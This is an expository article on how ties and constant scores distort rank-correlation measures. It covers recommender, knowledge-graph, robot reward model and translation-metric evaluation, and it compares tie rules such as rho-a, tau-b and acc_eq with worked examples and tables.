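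Guo, Chen and colleagues measured how much input order can matter in tests of recommender systems in their 2026 workshop paper, *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*. Each row of their Amazon data held one product that a user had gone on to review, followed by 30 randomly sampled products, and the score function had to rank the reviewed product near the top. They kept the products and scores fixed in 30,000 rows and changed only how the evaluator broke ties. One rule was a stable sort, and the other ordered tied products by a hash, a reproducible scrambling of the user and product identifiers that doesn't depend on position in the row.

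The measure was NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten places), which measures top-k ranking and is not rho. With one correct product, it is 1/log₂(r + 1) if that product ranks r-th in the top ten and 0 otherwise. First place scores 1, second 0.63 and tenth 0.29.

| Data and score function | NDCG@10, ties in input order | NDCG@10, ties by hash |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, attribute overlap | 0.8474 | 0.1702 |
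| Amazon, residualised attributes | 0.1689 | 0.1685 |
| MovieLens, tag overlap | 0.8380 | 0.2332 |
| MovieLens, item popularity | 0.5905 | 0.5905 |

The first score function compares products with the user's history on three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a product is fragrance-free. Three attributes allow at most eight different scores, so a row of 31 products must contain ties. The correct product tied with at least one other in 98.84% of rows, and it won every tie because it came first in the row.

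The residualised score uses the same attributes but subtracts what other data about the product and the user already predict. Only 0.39% of its rows have ties, and the result hardly changed. The first function appears five times as good as the residualised one when ties stay in input order, but the two are practically equal when ties are broken by hash, and neither is then much better than a constant. A constant score ties all 31 products and has an expected NDCG@10 of 0.1466 if their order is random.

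Guo and colleagues recommend a row-permutation test to detect evaluators that break ties by input order. The tester shuffles the items in each row, keeping each item with its score and label, and checks that the evaluator returns the same ranking. To test rho this way, the tester would shuffle the answers together with their scores and reference ranks.

Moving only the correct item to a random place does not break ties fairly. Suppose a row has two wrong items, the first tied with the correct item and the second scoring lower. If the correct item goes into one of the three possible places at random, it lands ahead of the tied item one time in three, whereas a fair tie-break would put it ahead half the time.

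The row-permutation test detects dependence on input order. It does not detect a length term, random noise, or ties already broken by rounding error, because in those cases the stored scores differ and shuffling the rows does not change them.

The audit covers two datasets and deliberately simple score functions, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Two other studies found large numbers of ties in neural networks, even though learned functions return finely graded numbers.

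*A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019) examines models that fill in a missing entry in a database of facts. Several published evaluations put the correct entry first in the list of candidates, so a model that gave every candidate the same score would get a perfect result. In one example from a model called ConvKB, 8,520 of 14,541 wrong entries had the same score as the right one. The network replaces negative values with zero, and this set nearly all of its internal values to zero, so many different entries got the same score. Another model, CapsE, had a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct entry's rank) of 0.511 when the correct entry was placed first and 0.150 when it was placed at random.

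Ma and Cheng (2026), in *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?*, traced a similar failure to an extra sigmoid that several systems for recommending items to groups of people applied to their scores. A sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. It preserves order in exact arithmetic, but in single precision the sigmoid of any number above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, so raw scores of 20 and 40 tie.

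On one dataset, the system DHMAE tied an average of 5,524 items for first place. It appeared to rank the correct item first in 97.82% of tests, but this fell to 0.02% when Ma and Cheng averaged over all orderings of the ties, and it was still 0.02% after they retrained the system without the extra sigmoid. Another system, DGGVAE, fell from 93.2% to 6.1% with the same averaging, then rose to 22.7% after retraining, which suggests that the sigmoid had hidden some real ability as well as inflating the original result.

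Lower precision alone does not prevent a perfect correlation. The five scores around 0.7 become equal in single precision, but rho is still 1.0 if the code ranks them with a stable sort and the file lists the answers from worst to best.

### The shortcut formula on constant scores

The shortcut ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) can turn a constant into a moderate or perfect correlation even if the program handles the ranks properly. Suppose a score function gives all n items the same score while the reference ranks them strictly from 1 to n. Each item gets the average rank (n + 1)/2, so each difference d is the distance of a reference rank from the mean rank. The sum of the squared differences is the reference's own sum of squared deviations, n(n² − 1)/12. Substituting this gives

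ρ = 1 − (6/12) = 0.5.

With five items, the differences are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, so Σd² is 10 and the coefficient is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. The result is the same for any number of items and any reference order, so the average over thousands of groups is also 0.5. *TrustRoboReward* uses 0.5 as its threshold for a strong correlation.

If the reference also ties all the items, for example because the raters gave every answer four stars, every item has the same average rank in both lists. Every d is then zero, and the shortcut returns 1.0. If this happens in a fifth of the groups in a test set and the rest have strict rankings, a constant function would average 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6. Pearson's formula on the ranks is undefined for every group in the set.

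Partial ties also distort the shortcut. Suppose a function scores the worst of five answers highest and ties the other four. Pearson's formula gives a rho of −0.71, but the shortcut gives −0.25, which makes a bad score function look nearly harmless.

SAS and SciPy avoid these errors by applying Pearson's formula to average ranks. But more than one version of the coefficient is in use, and the University of Warwick's *Using Python (and R) to calculate Rank Correlations* notes that they treat tied data differently. Even established software may be unreliable on heavily tied data. A user of Apache Spark, a system for processing large datasets, reported that its Spearman coefficient changed between runs on 108 million rows with only three or four distinct values per column. The user suspected the ties but had not confirmed the cause.

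## Robot reward models tested against the order of video frames

A robot reward model gives each frame of a robot video a value for how much of the task is done. Value-order correlation (VOC) is the rank correlation between these values and the order of the frames. In a competent demonstration, later frames should show more progress, so the frame order serves as the reference ranking and nobody has to label the video.

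*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced VOC to test a method called Generative Value Learning (GVL). GVL gives a vision-language model 30 frames of a video and a description of the task, and asks it what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. For an expert video of T frames, the ideal value at frame t is t/T.

Researchers usually test such values by training a robot on them. This is impractical to repeat across hundreds of tasks, and impossible on robots they don't have. Earlier researchers had plotted the values for a few expert videos and checked whether the curves rose smoothly, and VOC turns this "eye-test" into a number. Ma and colleagues also expected VOC to grade videos. A clumsy robot pauses and retries, so its frames repeat, and a good model's values should not rise steadily.

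One of their tests used 20 trajectories from each of the 50 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of academic robot data. Most of GVL's 1,000 VOC scores were well above zero. LIV, an earlier model that measures how closely an image matches the goal, did no better than chance when the goal was a sentence but came close to GVL when it was the video's last frame. Ma and colleagues point out that frames tend to look more like the last one as a video goes on, so a model can do well with a last-frame goal by measuring visual similarity alone.

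GVL shuffles the frames before giving them to the model, but keeps the first frame in place as an anchor because many videos are just as plausible in reverse. Without shuffling, the model returned steadily rising values whatever the video showed, and failed attempts had VOC scores much like those of successful ones. Ma and colleagues suspect that vision-language models learn to rely on chronology because their training videos are in order. With shuffling, successes and failures had clearly different VOC scores, and treating a VOC above 0.5 as a sign of success was right 71% of the time in simulation.

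This protection applies only to models that receive shuffled frames. Many robot reward models read video in order, so they can still use time as a cue.

### What the printed formula gives a constant

Ma and colleagues print VOC as

VOC = rank-correlation(argsort(v), arange(T)),

where v is the list of predicted values and arange(T) is the list 0, 1, …, T − 1. Argsort(v) lists the frame numbers from the lowest value to the highest. (The paper writes v in shuffled order, but the program has to put the values back in time order first, or even perfect predictions would get a random score.)

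Argsort returns the frame indices sorted by value, not the rank of each frame, but when there are no ties, both lists have the same Spearman correlation with frame order. If four frames have the values 10, 30, 40 and 20, their ranks, counted from 0, are 0, 2, 3, 1, while argsort gives 0, 3, 1, 2. The squared differences from 0, 1, 2, 3 add up to 6 for both lists, so rho is 0.4 either way. In general, if frame i has rank r(i), argsort puts i in position r(i), so the frame contributes (r(i) − i)² to one sum and (i − r(i))² to the other. Kendall's tau is also the same for both lists.

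This equivalence fails when v contains ties. If v is constant, a stable sort leaves the frames in their original order, so argsort(v) equals arange(T) and VOC is 1.0.

This follows from the printed formula, which specifies no tie rule, and is not a measured result. A program's output depends on how its code ranks the values. For example, code that passes them directly to SciPy's Spearman function avoids the false 1.0.

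If a robot stands still for a whole video, every frame looks the same, and a good model scores each one 0%. With a stable sort, the formula then returns a perfect VOC, so a filter that keeps videos above 0.5 would keep this one as a success. Shuffling the frames doesn't help, because the error occurs in the scoring code after the model has scored the frames.

Partial ties can even change the sign of rho. Suppose a model gives five frames 50% and the last frame 0%, because the robot has dropped the object. With average ranks, rho is −0.65. With a stable sort, argsort gives 5, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the formula returns +0.14. Such ties are likely in practice, because a model that outputs only multiples of ten has just 11 possible values for 30 frames.

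### A clock with a perfect score

VOC compares a model's values with time, so a function that simply outputs the fraction of the video that has elapsed should get a perfect score. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, included this function as a control in a test of 27 evaluators, a mix of specialised robot reward models and general-purpose models.

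The test set has 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when the robot completed part of a task, failed an attempt or undid earlier work. A program turned those marks into a curve of task completion, which can go down, unlike the frame number.

Liang and colleagues report three measures. Their VOC is averaged over successful executions and uses Pearson's coefficient, so it is not a rank correlation, although a model that output only the elapsed time would score 1.0 with either kind of coefficient. Tau-a compares the final scores of different executions of the same task with how complete each execution was. The falling F1 score measures how well the model identifies one-second steps in which completion fell. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted falls that were real) and recall (the share of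 real falls that the model predicted).

| Evaluator | VOC | tau-a | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| PRIMO-R1-7B | 0.828 | 0.285 | 0.154 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
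| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.235 |
| VLAC-8B | 0.414 | 0.120 | 0.169 |
| TOPReward (8B) | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 |

The clock had a higher VOC than any evaluator. It gives every execution the same final score, so no pair is concordant or discordant and tau-a is 0 (tau-b would be undefined). It never predicts a fall, so its falling F1 is also 0.

RoboReward shows the same problem in a trained model. It grades progress on five levels, and its output stayed the same on 73% of the steps where the task had moved forwards or backwards. Its VOC was still among the highest of the specialised evaluators, but its falling F1 was the lowest.

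Liang and colleagues found a Spearman correlation between VOC and falling F1 of 0.38 across the 18 specialised evaluators that could be compared, and 0.71 across the seven general-purpose vision-language models. With so few models, neither figure differs significantly from zero. The 0.38 also depends heavily on RoboReward and PRIMO-R1, and recomputing it from the published scores without them gives about 0.79. VOC therefore agreed fairly well with falling F1 for most of these models and failed badly on two, but a developer can't tell from a new model's VOC whether the two measures agree for that model.

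The measure of falls has weaknesses too. The program that draws the completion curve gives temporary credit during an attempt and removes it if the attempt fails, which accounts for about half of the 1,702 falls. Giving credit only after an attempt succeeds seems a reasonable way to score progress, but a model that did this would miss all of those falls. Only 66 falls, from seven executions, followed the loss of something the robot had already achieved.

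Liang and colleagues also looked at the 131 executions in which the task was unfinished or the completion curve went down. On most of these executions, the output of 17 of the 27 evaluators correlated more closely with elapsed time than with task completion. However, the median difference was small, at no more than 0.05 for any evaluator.

### Playing the video backwards

Reversing a video can help separate progress from time, and *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reversal in training. Its model, VLAC, takes two frames and a task description and predicts the progress from the first frame to the second. The labels are calculated from the frames' positions in the video. Moving from frame i to frame i + Δt in a video of T frames counts as progress of Δt/(T − i), so going from frame 40 to frame 70 of 100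 completes half of what remains.

VLAC also trains on the same pairs in reverse, with negative labels. If the pixels of two frames differ by less than 1%, the label is zero, which discourages the model from predicting progress when nothing has moved. In 5% of cases, Zhai and colleagues attach the wrong task description and again set the label to zero.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cycle-VOC, which is computed on a successful video played forwards and then backwards as one continuous sequence. It averages two Spearman correlations, one between the model's values and rising progress in the forward half, and one between its values and falling progress in the backward half. The backward correlation is +1 if the values fall steadily as the robot's work is undone. The values of a model that only tracks elapsed time keep rising, so it scores +1 on the forward half and −1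 on the backward half, for a Cycle-VOC of 0.

RoboValue computes ordinary VOC with Spearman's coefficient and assigns zero to constant predictions, so a constant can't get the perfect score that the argsort formula allows. Whether a constant should score zero is a separate dispute. A third measure, Memory-VOC, calculates VOC on long tasks in which similar-looking scenes recur, so the model needs a memory of what the robot has already done.

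| Score function | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clock | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| RoboMeter-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.73 | 0.82 | −0.24 |
| VLAC-8B, given one demonstration | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

TOPReward prompts a vision-language model to judge whether the robot has completed the task and uses the log probability of the answer "True" as its score. If its correlation on forward videos was about the same as its VOC, its correlation on reversed videos must have been about −0.43. That would mean its scores tended to rise even as the reversed videos showed the task being undone. Liu and colleagues had removed the written timestamps from the video input, so the model was not reading the time from text.

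RynnValue predicts how many seconds remain until the task is complete. Its developers tried to suppress its reliance on time by sampling frames at irregular intervals and shuffling their order during training. It handles reversal much better than TOPReward, but its Memory-VOC is negative. A score that only tracks elapsed time gets a perfect Memory-VOC, so TOPReward's 0.91 is weak evidence that it uses memory. GPT-6.1 Sol did well on all three, though its prompt included instructions to keep credit for finished work and lower the estimate if that work was undone.

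Cycle-VOC is not very informative for models that process one image at a time, because they give each frame the same value whether the video plays forward or backward. LIV, for example, scored 0.083 on both VOC and Cycle-VOC. Like rho, Cycle-VOC ignores the size of the changes, so a nearly constant output that rises and falls with true progress would score 1.0 rather than the zero given to constant outputs.

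Reversed video also looks quite different from a real accident. A dropped object falls forward in time, as Liang and colleagues observe, but a successful grasp played backwards shows the gripper gently returning the object to the table. A model can therefore learn to recognise backward motion without learning to recognise failure.

### The case for data on bad behaviour

A more direct fix is to compare good executions with bad ones. A clock gives both the same final score, so it has no advantage in this comparison. In Liang and colleagues' data, 28 tasks had executions that ended at different levels of completion. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete execution 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice and only 38% for TOPReward.

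Such a test requires recordings of failures, which are scarce. Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations collected to teach robots what to do. In these recordings, time, movement and progress increase together, so a test on them can't distinguish a model that follows progress from one that follows time or movement. Liang and colleagues cite Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), who argue that good reward models need data on bad behaviour. Tian and colleagues found, on a real robot, that learned reward models assigned too much reward to unsafe behaviour and to behaviour that only superficially resembled the task.

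Detection also depended on the kind of failure. When the general-purpose vision-language models scored whole videos in order, they detected 12% to 39% of the falls that followed a drop or a failed release, but at most 6% of those that followed a placement in the wrong location. Putting a product in the wrong basket involves the same grasp, movement and release as putting it in the right one, so the model has to compare the result with the instruction to detect the mistake.

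Liu and colleagues staged failures by having people operate robots remotely. The robot makes an error and either carries on, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. The pass rule is strict, since a model's values must move in the expected direction at every stage of a case. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.96 on Cycle-VOC but passed 33% of these cases, compared with 17% for random values. A model can therefore score high on Cycle-VOC and still usually misjudge some part of a failure or recovery.

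The case for using failure data seems strong for testing but weaker for training. VLAC-Cut trained on executions with failures, regressions and recoveries, and it had the highest falling F1 of the specialised evaluators given a single camera view. But it detected only 15% of the cases where something already achieved was lost. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is not a specialised robot reward model, had a higher falling F1, though its prompt mentioned that progress could be undone. Good prompts and general visual knowledge may provide some of the benefits that advocates of failure data expect from it.

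### What VOC can still be used for

VOC remains an easy way to reject models, and it needs no labelled data. If a model can't put the frames of a clean, successful demonstration in roughly the right order, its values are unlikely to help a robot learn. Random values, for example, have a VOC of about zero. The exceptions are repetitive tasks such as wiping and stirring, which, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, may have no unique frame order.

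A model with a high VOC was also more likely to rank whole executions well, even if it missed the moments when things went wrong. In the published scores of Liang and colleagues' 18 specialised evaluators, the Spearman correlation between VOC and tau-a is about 0.75, compared with 0.38 between VOC and falling F1. RoboReward, for example, failed to detect falls but still worked well for choosing which recordings to keep. When Liang and colleagues kept the tenth of executions with its highest final scores, 93% were fully complete, compared with 47% for a random selection.

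Ma and colleagues used GVL's values to weight the training data for seven two-armed robot tasks and ran each trained policy ten times. Success improved on four tasks, stayed the same on one and got worse on two, which had the lowest VOC scores, 0.09 and 0.19. The rho between VOC and improvement is 0.64, which is not statistically significant with only seven tasks, but not using GVL's values where VOC was very low would have avoided both declines.

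Ma and colleagues also use VOC to screen datasets. RT-1, a set of human-operated demonstrations, averaged 0.74, while DROID, a large household dataset, averaged −0.01. Many of the low-scoring DROID videos they inspected had poor camera angles or hid the arm or the objects, so the robot may have done the task well despite the low score. RoboNet, which contains undirected robot movements, averaged −0.85. This is harder to explain because videos with no consistent direction should average around zero.

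Liang and colleagues recommend reporting the clock's score beside a model's progress scores and testing separately whether the model lowers its estimate when work is undone. RoboValue keeps VOC, but it counts for only 2% of the overall leaderboard score. Within the progress category, VOC counts for 10%, Memory-VOC for 40% and the reversed-order correlation for 50%. A clock therefore gains 50 points for perfect scores on the first two and loses 50 on the reversed video, so it scores zero, the same as a constant.

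## What a constant score should count as

Suppose a reward model gives the same score to all five answers about removing red wine. Rho is then zero divided by zero, and the tester has to choose how to record it. The tester can leave the result undefined, drop the group from the average, count it as zero (as RoboValue does), or give credit for each pair of answers that people also rated equal. On one set of translation data, which of two metrics looks better depends on this choice.

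### Leaving the result undefined

The argument for calling the correlation undefined is that a constant list has no order to compare with the reference. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) explains this geometrically for Kendall's tau-b. Each pair of items gets +1 if the first has the higher score, −1 if it has the lower score, and 0 if they tie. Five answers make ten pairs, so each ranking becomes a vector of ten numbers, and tau-b is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A vector's length, which Vigna calls its "untieness", is the square root of the number of untied pairs. A constant list gives ten zeros, so its vector has no length or direction, and the angle is undefined.

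In line with this reasoning, SciPy returns "not a number" (NaN) if either list is constant. It gives the same warning whether the reward model failed to separate five different answers or the raters gave every answer four stars.

If a tester averages rho over a thousand groups and it is undefined for one of them, the ordinary mean is undefined too. SciPy's nan_policy setting doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to missing values in the input scores. Some software, such as the Python library pandas, skips undefined values by default when it computes a mean, so a tester can drop those groups without deciding to.

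### Dropping the group

A score function is most likely to tie items that are hard to tell apart, and it would probably have done badly on groups of such items. Dropping constant groups can therefore make the function look better than it is, though dropping them seems harmless if they are rare and unrelated to difficulty.

Deutsch and colleagues call this the "NaN problem" and demonstrate it with Metric-X, one of the two best metrics in the 2022 translation-metrics task at WMT. Metric-X almost never gives two translations the same score. The researchers divided its score range into buckets of equal width and replaced each score with its bucket number. With buckets 0.1 wide, a group with scores of 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74 would become constant and drop out of the average, while a group with scores of 0.15, 0.42 and 0.88 would stay. With few buckets, fewer groups remained in the average, and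 the average tau-b rose far above its original value even though bucketing only removes information.

A little algebra shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose the average correlation over G groups is r̄, and the function's correlation on one of them is r. Making that group constant changes the average to

(G r̄ − r) / (G − 1) if the tester drops it, and r̄ − r/G if the tester counts it as zero.

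If groups with constant scores are dropped, a function can raise its average by giving constant scores on any group where its correlation r is below the average r̄. If those groups count as zero, doing this raises the average only when r is negative. For example, a function with correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 on four groups has an average of 0.5. If it gave constant scores on the last two instead, its average would be 0.85 with those groups dropped and 0.425 with them counted as zero.

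Something like this affected the real 2022 results for English to German. MaTESe, a metric that marks errors in a translation and adds up their severity, gives the same score to every translation in which it finds no errors. Its average tau-b was 0.281, slightly ahead of Metric-X at 0.270, but that average covered only 773 groups and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 groups, Metric-X averaged 0.296. Its average on the other 360 works out at about 0.21, so the groups missing from MaTESe's average were indeed harder.

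A tester who drops groups can reduce the problem by reporting how many remain and comparing metrics only on groups where every metric's correlation is defined. This fixes the comparison between two metrics, but it still leaves out the hard cases, and with many metrics, few groups may remain. Switching from Kendall's tau to Spearman or Pearson does not help, because both are also undefined for a constant list.

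### Counting it as zero

The usual reason for assigning a constant score a rho of zero is that it contains no information about the order and should get no credit. A function that orders items at random also has an average rho of zero, so under this rule a constant score rates the same as guessing.

Deutsch and colleagues object that giving constant scores a correlation of zero penalises a metric for tying items that are equal or nearly equal. The objection is weaker when people tie the whole group, because the correlation is then undefined for every score function. If each one gets zero, all the averages fall together and their order stays the same. The penalty is unfair when people tie almost the whole group. Suppose they give four of the five answers five stars and the last one four stars, which ties six of the ten pairs. A reward model that ties all five answers matches people on those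 six pairs but gets zero. A model that adds random noise to the same constant matches them on none of the six, and its expected rho is also zero.

The zeros would mostly be fair for MaTESe. Metric-X had a defined correlation on all 360 disputed groups, so the human scores within each group were not all the same. Counting MaTESe's missing correlations on those groups as zero lowers its average from 0.281 to about 0.19.

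Whether a score is constant also depends on how the data are grouped. A function that takes only the source text as input gives every translation of a sentence the same score, but its scores differ between sentences. Its correlation averaged over sentences is zero under the zero rule, but its correlation over the pooled data can be respectable if it predicts which sentences are hard to translate.

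### Rho-a, the average over random tie-breaks

Assigning a constant score a correlation of zero by hand leaves an awkward jump. If even one item in a group of a hundred has a different score, the rule no longer applies and ordinary rho is defined again. The formula for a coefficient called rho-a gives a constant score a correlation of zero and treats partial ties in the same way. Kendall described rho-a in his 1948 book *Rank Correlation Methods*, and *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) revived it.

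Rho-a is the expected value of Spearman's rho if chance breaks every tie. Whichever way the ties fall, the resulting ranks have the mean m = (n + 1)/2 and, as in the shortcut formula, squared deviations that add up to (n³ − n)/12. The denominator of Pearson's formula is therefore the same for every tie-break, and

ρ = 12/(n³ − n) × Σ (xᵢ − m)(yᵢ − m),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the tie-broken ranks. Only the sum varies. Chance breaks the ties in the two lists independently, so the expected value of each product is the product of the expected values. The expected rank of a tied item is its average rank, because it is equally likely to land in each of the positions that the tied items share. Write x̄ᵢ and ȳᵢ for the average ranks. Multiplying out the brackets gives Σ x̄ᵢȳᵢ − n(n + 1)²/4, and so

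ρ-a = 12 Σ x̄ᵢȳᵢ / (n³ − n) − 3(n + 1)/(n − 1).

If the scores are constant, every x̄ᵢ is (n + 1)/2. The ȳᵢ add up to n(n + 1)/2, so the products x̄ᵢȳᵢ add up to n(n + 1)²/4. This makes the first term 3(n + 1)/(n − 1), which equals the term subtracted from it, so rho-a is 0 and the calculation never divides by zero. With five answers, rho-a is 12 × 45/120 − 18/4 = 4.5 − 4.5 = 0.

For the reward model that tied only answers C and D, rho-a is 0.95 and ordinary rho is 0.975. The difference grows as scores get coarser. If people rank four answers without ties and a function only separates the top two from the bottom two, rho-a is 0.80 and ordinary rho is 0.89.

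Schütt and colleagues, who work on representational similarity analysis, needed a coefficient without that bonus. The method compares brain activity with computer models. Researchers show people images, record the pattern of brain activity for each one, and calculate how much the patterns differ for every pair of images. A model of vision predicts the same table of differences, and a rank correlation measures how well the prediction fits. Some models predict many ties. For example, a model in which only the category matters would predict the same difference for all pairs of faces. Under ordinary rho, such a model could score higher than one that also ranked the pairs within the category, even if that ranking was no worse than chance.

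An earlier guide to the method, by Nili and colleagues (2014), recommended tau-a because it is also an average over tie-breaks. Schütt and colleagues prefer rho-a because it is faster to compute and makes the noise ceiling easier to find. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best correlation that any model could reach given how much people's brains differ. Computing it requires the table with the highest average correlation with everyone's data. For rho-a, that table is just the mean of everyone's ranks. For tau-a, finding it is equivalent to solving the Kemeny-Young voting problem, which takes too long for tables of this size (forty images already give 780 pairs to put in order). In their simulations, tau-a, tau-b, rho-a and ordinary rho were about equally good at telling models apart, so choosing rho-a seems to lose little sensitivity.

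Rho-a averages over tie-breaks, so it does not depend on any single one. This also answers Vigna's objection that breaking ties arbitrarily is unacceptable when large sets of items have the same score. In the network of links between English Wikipedia pages, for example, 99.95% of pages have the same number of incoming links as some other page, so one arbitrary tie-break could produce almost any order among them.

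When the reference contains ties, random tie-breaking separates those too, so even a score function that reproduces the reference exactly gets a correlation below 1. The loss is small for measured brain distances, which rarely tie, but larger for translation ratings, which often do.

### Credit for correct ties

In the 2022 data, human raters gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs of German translations of the same English sentence. In 40% of all pairs, the raters had found no errors in either translation. Deutsch and colleagues argue that a metric should get credit for matching such ties, and they propose a pairwise accuracy called acc_eq:

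acc_eq = (P + B) / (number of all pairs),

where P is the number of concordant pairs, as before, and B is the number of pairs tied in both lists. It runs from 0 to 1, and it is never undefined.

They illustrate it with six translations that people score h = [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2]. Metric m₁ returns [0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1] and m₂ returns [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. People tie six of the 15 pairs. Metric m₁ ties the same six, orders eight others correctly and swaps the last two translations, so its tau-b is (8 − 1)/√(9 × 9) = 0.78 and its acc_eq is (8 + 6)/15 = 0.93. Metric m₂ orders all nine untied pairs correctly but separates the six that people tied, so its tau-b is 9/√(9 × 15) = 0.77 and its acc_eq is 9/15 = 0.60. The table adds rho and rho-a for the same lists, and includes an exact copy of h and a constant for comparison.

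| Scores | rho | rho-a | tau-b | acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of h | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| m₁ | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| m₂ | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Constant | undefined | 0 | undefined | 0.40 |

Tau-b gives nearly the same score to a metric with one mistake and a metric with six. Rho-a gives m₂ a higher score than m₁ and the same score as the exact copy, because random tie-breaking doesn't penalize a metric for putting four equal translations in order.

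The constant gets 0.40 because people tied 40% of the pairs. If t is the share of pairs that people tied, a constant gets t, while a function that orders items at random and never ties gets (1 − t)/2 on average. A constant therefore beats random ordering whenever t is above one third. If people never tie, as with the order of video frames, a constant gets 0 and random ordering gets 0.5.

The share of ties in the human ratings also limits the acc_eq of metrics that never produce ties. On the English-German data, a constant gets 0.534, while a metric that never tied two translations would get at most 0.466, even if it correctly ordered every pair that people had rated differently. The constant came fourth of 18 metrics, well above Metric-X at 0.325. Deutsch and colleagues therefore intended acc_eq to be used with tie calibration, which treats sufficiently small score differences as ties. With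 calibration, the constant comes last.

The two metrics from the NaN problem change places several times as the rule changes:

| Rule | Metric-X | MaTESe |
|---|---|---|
| tau-b, constant groups dropped | 0.270 | 0.281 |
| tau-b, only the 773 shared groups | 0.296 | 0.281 |
| tau-b, zero for constant scores in the 1,133 groups | 0.270 | about 0.19 |
| acc_eq | 0.325 | 0.582 |
| acc_eq with tie calibration | 0.605 | 0.582 |

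### Judgement or missing answer

These rules reflect a disagreement about what a tie means. When an expert finds no errors in two translations and gives both a perfect score, the tie is a judgement, and a metric that also ties them is right about the pair. Tie credit fits this case. Zero or rho-a fits when a robot reward model gives thirty frames of a working robot the same value, because the frames do have an order and the model has failed to supply it.

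If the reference has no ties, no tie in the scores can be correct. If it has ties, the tester has to ask whether the tied items are really equal, because some ties come from the rating scale. The WMT raters' scores are sums of error penalties, usually 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so two translations with one minor error each will tie even if one reads better. When Deutsch and colleagues divided each total by the translation's length in their English-Russian data, the share of tied pairs fell from 44% to 37%, so roughly a sixth of the ties depended on the scoring formula.

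You can't tell from one constant group whether the score function detected equality or failed to respond, but you can from its scores across many groups. Deutsch and colleagues suggest reporting precision for ties (the share of the metric's ties that people also scored as ties) and recall for ties (the share of people's ties that the metric reproduces), with similar figures for correctly ordered pairs. On the English-German data, a metric that always gave the same score would have a tie recall of 1.0 and a tie precision of 0.53, and it would order none of the pairs that people scored differently.

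We can calculate from MaTESe's published scores that it reproduced about 83% of people's ties. When it tied a pair, people had also tied that pair about 62% of the time, which is a little better than the constant's 53%. Some of MaTESe's ties look like judgements, but many were missing answers that happened to match the most common human verdict.

The right measure also depends on how the scores are used. If a chatbot has to show one of five answers and the reward model ties them all, the system has to pick one arbitrarily. This does no harm if the answers are equally good, but otherwise the choice is no better than chance. Rho-a suits this case because it measures how well the scores rank the answers after ties are broken at random. A developer checking whether a new translation system improves on the old one needs a metric that can show no difference, so acc_eq is more relevant there.

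### Tie rules in the translation-metrics task

The WMT organisers have repeatedly changed how they count ties. In the table, T is the number of pairs tied only by the metric, and Q is the number of discordant pairs. The last column assumes that people did not tie every pair.

| Years | Measure for individual translations | Result for a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 and 2017–2020 | (P − Q − T)/(P + Q + T) | −1 |
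| 2013 | (P − Q)/(P + Q) | undefined |
| 2014–2016 | (P − Q)/(P + Q + T) | 0 |
| 2021–2022 | tau-b | undefined |
| since 2023 | acc_eq, alongside Pearson's coefficient | share of pairs people tied |

The rules before 2021 left out every pair of translations that human raters had tied. In 2010 the organisers did not want to penalise a metric for scoring two translations slightly differently when raters considered them equal, and in later years they used only pairs with a large gap between the human scores. Crowdworkers supplied many of those scores, so a tie was weak evidence of equal quality. Since 2020, expert translators have marked individual errors, which makes ties more trustworthy and strengthens the argument for rewarding metrics that match them.

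The rule from 2010 counted each of the metric's ties as an error. Breaking a tie at random has an even chance of producing a concordant pair, so any metric with many ties could improve its result this way. MaTESe scored −0.459 under this rule on the English-German data, and random tie-breaking would have raised that to about 0.15 without adding any information about the translations.

acc_eq soon attracted criticism, some of it from one of its inventors. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, list it with two forms of Pearson's coefficient as the measures that the task has often used for individual translations. (WMT (2025) has since merged the task with the one on quality estimation, which scores translations without a reference translation.) Their complaint is that acc_eq, like any rank measure, counts a trivial difference between two translations as much as a serious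 one.

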